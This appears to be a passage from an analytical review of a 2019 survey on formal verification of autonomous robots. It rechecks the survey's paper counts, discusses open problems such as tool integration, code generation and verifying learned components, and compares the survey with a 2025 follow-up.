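Software frameworks let engineers build and verify a robot's software with the same set of tools. In BIP, the most common framework in the core set, engineers build a program from small state-transition systems and then check the whole program for deadlocks and other faults. Luckcuck and colleagues call frameworks the next most popular approach after model checking, but the ten papers they list under frameworks describe only four of them. Five of the ten papers concern BIP, and at least four of those use the same robot, a rover called Dala.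 The count is therefore better evidence of a few productive groups than of wide adoption.

### Checking the counts

The model-checking row of the survey's table has 32 entries, but it lists Webster and colleagues' 2011 study of the pilotless aircraft twice and includes the two MCMAS papers that are missing from the core set list. Without the duplicate and those two papers, the row has 29 papers. A study of a robotic mine detector is also missing from the list but is counted in the totals for state-transition systems and temporal logic, which should therefore be 32 and 26.

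The model-checking row also omits at least three core papers that the survey elsewhere describes as using model checking, including the one by Kloetzer and colleagues. Adding those three brings the total back to 32. None of these errors changes the order of the approaches.

The table lists no approach for 22 of the 63 core papers. Some of these papers only specify a system. Others use techniques that have no row in the table, such as reachability analysis, which calculates all the positions a vehicle could reach. One team used it to check whether two automated cars could safely avoid a driver on the wrong side of the road. The approach counts therefore leave out some verification work, so model checking's share of all verification methods is less certain than its large lead suggests.

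Luckcuck and colleagues also contributed heavily to model checking's lead. Eleven of the 63 core papers have at least one of them as a co-author, and all 11 use model checking. They did not necessarily select papers unfairly, since Fisher, Dennis and Dixon were prominent researchers in a small field. Without these 11 papers, model checking would still be far ahead, with 18 of the remaining 52 papers, or 21 with the three omitted ones, but its share would fall from about half to between 35 and 40 per cent.

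### Why model checking might be so common

Luckcuck and colleagues speculate that model checking is popular because it is automatic and, since it resembles exhaustive testing, easy to explain. They did not ask researchers why they chose it.

Their other explanation is partly circular. They suggest that state-transition systems and temporal logic are popular because good model checkers exist for them, and that model checking is popular partly because there are many papers on temporal logic. Both could be true, since good tools attract users, who then improve the tools. But then model checking may lead partly because it was established early, so its lead is weak evidence that it suits robots better than the alternatives.

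## The gaps the survey named, later evidence on them, and how the survey has been used

Luckcuck and colleagues listed several gaps in answer to their third research question, which was about the limits of current methods. Robot developers resist formal methods, and a model written for one tool seldom works in another. Engineers get little guidance on which method to choose and have no general way to combine several. The step from a verified model to program code usually lacks a proof, and researchers share few models or realistic case studies.

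Most of these gaps were still open in June 2026, according to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Their report came out of a five-day workshop in 2024 that all five of the survey's authors attended, so it is not an independent check on the list.

### Reluctant developers and scarce evidence

According to Luckcuck and colleagues, developers see formal methods as a complicated extra step that lengthens a project without improving the product. The complaint is old, as the two papers they cite for it were published 19 years apart.

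Developers who think this way would need evidence that verification finds faults at a reasonable cost, and researchers have published little of it. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2022), reviewed 195 studies, including work on testing and simulation as well as formal verification. They counted only 20 that evaluated a method in an industrial setting, and their list includes one study twice. Many of the 195 gave no rigorous measure of how well the method worked. Others reported the number of states in a model or the time a check took, which measure the computation involved but not whether the check found anything that ordinary tests would have missed.

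The review covers work only up to 2019, so it cannot show whether things have improved since the survey. Companies may also verify robots without publishing the results. Araujo and colleagues asked 50 academics and 15 industry experts to check their search, and received detailed comments from seven academics and one person in industry.

Luckcuck and colleagues also found that tools were easier to obtain than realistic problems to try them on. The studies they surveyed introduced 37 new tools, 30 of which were publicly available, but about half of the academic case studies were small examples that other teams could not easily reuse. This makes methods hard to compare. If one team verifies a drone in 20 seconds and another takes an hour to verify a rover, the difference may come from the robots rather than the methods.

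Some shared test problems exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a competition in a simulated warehouse, where one team monitored the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker. But Farrell and colleagues list a curated set of benchmark case studies as a goal for the next ten years.

### Choosing and connecting methods

An engineer who has modelled the home robot with the smoke alarm in SPIN has to rewrite the model for Uppaal to check a 30-second deadline, and again for PRISM to include the chance of a flat battery. Each version can introduce a mistake that the others lack. Luckcuck and colleagues suggested a common framework for translating between formalisms. Farrell and colleagues expect that making tools work together will take 10 to 20 years.

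The survey's main guidance on choosing a method is a table that matches each paper's formalisms and tools to its case study. An engineer can look up a similar robot and see what somebody tried, but not whether another method would have worked better. One group at the 2024 workshop proposed a more systematic approach and scored robots from 0 to 5 on ten criteria, such as the complexity of the software, the openness of the environment and how quickly a person would have to take over. An engineer could then compare a robot's profile with that of a verification method.

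However, the group scored only the robots, so half of the comparison is missing. They call their scores subjective, and some criteria hardly distinguish the robots. Every robot scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change.

Work on combining methods has progressed further. In one approach, the engineer writes a contract for each part of the robot, stating what the part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Suppose a rover's camera software guarantees to locate every rock to within 10 centimetres. The route planner assumes an error of no more than 20 centimetres and guarantees a path that avoids every rock. The camera's guarantee satisfies the planner's assumption, so the two contracts establish that the path is clear. The engineer can verify each part with whatever method suits it.

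The difficulty comes when the evidence differs in strength. The engineer might prove the planner correct but only test the camera. If the camera takes ten images a second and misplaces a rock in 1 per cent of them, the planner's assumption fails about once every ten seconds, and the proof does not cover those moments. Farrell and colleagues leave open how to calculate an overall level of confidence from such mixed evidence. They also ask how engineers can be sure that two methods applied to the same part check the same property.

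Luckcuck and colleagues proposed an Integrated Verification Environment to address several of these problems. The name adapts "integrated development environment", a program in which software engineers write, run and debug code. The proposed environment would let an engineer use different formalisms through a single interface that connects each one to its tools. For the home robot, it could send the deadline to Uppaal and the battery question to PRISM.

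This would make verification feel less like a separate step and might reduce developers' reluctance. But a shared interface does not guarantee that the two models describe the same robot, so developers would still need proof that the translations preserve the models' meaning. Luckcuck and colleagues did not provide a design. RoboTool does something similar on a small scale. Engineers can draw a RoboChart model and open a model checker from the same program, but RoboTool supports only RoboChart and a companion notation, RoboSim.

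### From a verified model to a working robot

Luckcuck and colleagues call the step from a formal model to program code "the last link". They found few projects that generated runnable code from a specification, and it was often unclear how that code related to the model. For example, a model might treat docking as a single step, while the program needs several steps, including a radio message that can get lost, and a proof about the model would not cover that loss.

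Even a proof about the code would not cover the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions. Earlier researchers had expected to verify compilers for special-purpose robot languages. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that many robots use programs written in general-purpose languages such as Python, Java or C++, whose tools are harder to verify.

In a 2024 project, a team built a drone that looks for a fire on the wall of a building, flies close to it and sprays it. They modelled the drone in RoboChart and RoboSim, which let them generate parts of a simulation automatically, and they tested whether the drone behaved as expected. Farrell and colleagues describe code generation that preserves the model's behaviour only as a "prospect" for this drone, so for now the evidence that its code matches the model comes from tests.

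Another team began with existing software for a robotic arm that grabs space debris. They wrote 20 formal requirements, used the program verifier Dafny for some of the checking, and added runtime monitors, which detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation proved problematic because of the limitations of the physical hardware, so correct code alone does not guarantee that a robot will work as required.

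### Deciding what counts as correct

The gaps listed in the survey mostly concern methods and tools. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give more attention to the prior step of working out what the robot should do. Their group includes Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who also co-wrote the survey, and researchers from industry and government.

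Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone would take about three million hours without an accident. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days, during which the public would share the road with unverified vehicles. Engineers instead divide the target into requirements for the sensors, brakes and control software. Leahy and colleagues want better ways to verify that such a division is correct and complete.

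The division is difficult because the parts need different kinds of description. A rule such as "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves recognising a person in sensor data, deciding to stop and operating the brakes. Engineers may verify each part separately and still struggle to draw a conclusion about the whole car.

Engineers also have to specify what a robot should do when it can no longer meet its requirements. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous roads or stop driving. The survey describes runtime monitors that can trigger a remedy, but someone has to choose and verify that remedy first. Leahy and colleagues suggest that robots might one day update their own verification after a change, though engineers would then have to verify the updating software.

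### What the 2025 follow-up found

Azaiez and colleagues repeated the survey on a larger scale, covering papers from 2007 to 2024. They searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar and got 20,764 results. After removing duplicates, they used software to discard papers whose title, abstract and keywords lacked a term for a formal method, for autonomy or for a type of machine. This left 428 papers, of which they kept 181 after closer reading.

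| Approach | 2019 survey (63 papers) | 2025 follow-up (181 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 32 (51%) | 130 (72%) |
| Theorem proving | 3 (5%) | 18 (10%) |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 (5%) | 24 (13%) |
| Combined methods | 8 (13%) | 31 (17%) |

All four shares rise, but much of the increase comes from how the two teams counted. The 2019 table lists no approach for 22 of its 63 papers. The follow-up treats formal specification on its own as an approach, and only 14 of its papers fall outside its totals for single and combined approaches. Once the duplicate and the two papers from outside the core set are removed, 29 of the 41 core papers with a listed approach in the 2019 table use model checking. That is 71 per cent, almost the same as in the follow-up. On this basis, combined methods fall from 20 to 17 per cent, although Azaiez and colleagues report a rise. Theorem proving and runtime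 monitoring still rise from 7 per cent each, but each of those starting figures is based on three papers.

The searches also differed. Azaiez and colleagues named three of the approaches in their search terms, which may have inflated the counts for those approaches. They considered only mobile robots, so they would have excluded the 2019 survey's traffic cameras. They also created two separate categories for formal synthesis, in which software generates a plan or controller from a specification. The two contain 17 and 15 entries. The 2019 table counts some work of this kind as model checking.

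The follow-up's yearly counts are better evidence of change because they come from a single search. Papers on runtime verification became much more common from 2013, and theorem proving has grown in recent years. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that researchers may be turning to theorem proving because of state explosion, but they did not test this. The whole field also grew, so more papers on a method does not always mean a larger share.

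### Machine learning

The survey's largest omission is machine learning, which Luckcuck and colleagues mention only briefly. Less had been published on it when they searched in 2018. Azaiez and colleagues found 31 papers that apply formal methods to at least one learned component. The yearly number trended upward from 2018 but was still no more than six in 2024. These papers use much the same approaches as the rest, except that controller synthesis is considerably more common.

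An engineer can often turn a hand-written controller into a set of states and steps. A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training, and usually no single number in it stands for "the path is clear". One way to verify it is to calculate the range of possible outputs for a range of inputs. Suppose part of a network computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0 and 0.2. The result must lie between 0.6 and 1.2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. A tool can repeat this calculation through the whole network, but the estimated ranges may become too wide to prove a property that is true.

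The engineer still needs a property to prove, and "recognises pedestrians" is hard to define mathematically. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian who is crossing the road. Some mistakes also matter more than others. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, but each counts as one error in a simple accuracy score.

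*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on robots with learned policies. A policy is the rule that selects a robot's next action, and in these robots it is usually a neural network. Some methods use a formal specification to guide training, while others check the policy afterwards.

Signal temporal logic is useful here because it can measure how well a robot satisfies a requirement. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people. If its closest approach is 0.7 metres, it satisfies the requirement with a margin of 0.2 metres. If its closest approach is 0.4 metres, it violates the requirement and the margin is −0.1 metres. A training program can use this number to train the robot to behave more safely, whereas a result of "false" would not distinguish a near miss from a collision.

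One way to check a policy afterwards is falsification, in which software searches for a situation where the policy breaks its specification. If it finds one, the engineer has a definite fault to fix, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the policy is safe. A shield instead blocks unsafe actions while a robot learns and after deployment. Like the Simplex design, it avoids the need to verify the whole learned component.

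Farrell, who co-wrote the survey, and colleagues have since added machine learning to its classification. They keep the division into external and internal challenges, but add "black-box components" to the external ones and treat the choice between explicit reasoning and machine learning as an internal one. They report progress in verifying neural networks in isolation. Turning those results into guarantees about a whole robot remains an open problem.

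### How researchers have used the survey

Independent researchers have used the survey in preparing new reviews. Araujo and colleagues used the papers it reviewed to validate and refine their own search. They also found that temporal logics and state-transition models were used most widely. This matches the survey's result but only partly confirms it, because they had refined their search with the same papers. Manganaris and colleagues cite the survey to show what earlier reviews covered, and note that robots based on deep learning have since become more prominent.

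Some of the survey's own authors have also used it in later work. Azaiez and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the survey, use it as the baseline for their follow-up. They call it a "guidebook" for people who want to apply formal methods to robots, but do not show how many engineers have used it that way. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues adopts the survey's list of challenges. Leahy and colleagues, two of whom also helped write the survey, do not cite it, but their paper has only 12 references.

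Luckcuck and Farrell also founded the International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems in 2019, the year the survey appeared in print. The survey may have helped attract interest in the workshop, but both could equally have come from the founders' existing interests. According to Farrell and colleagues, the series often lacks detailed, industry-scale examples. Its organisers held the 2024 meeting jointly with AREA, a workshop series on agents and robots where such examples are more common.
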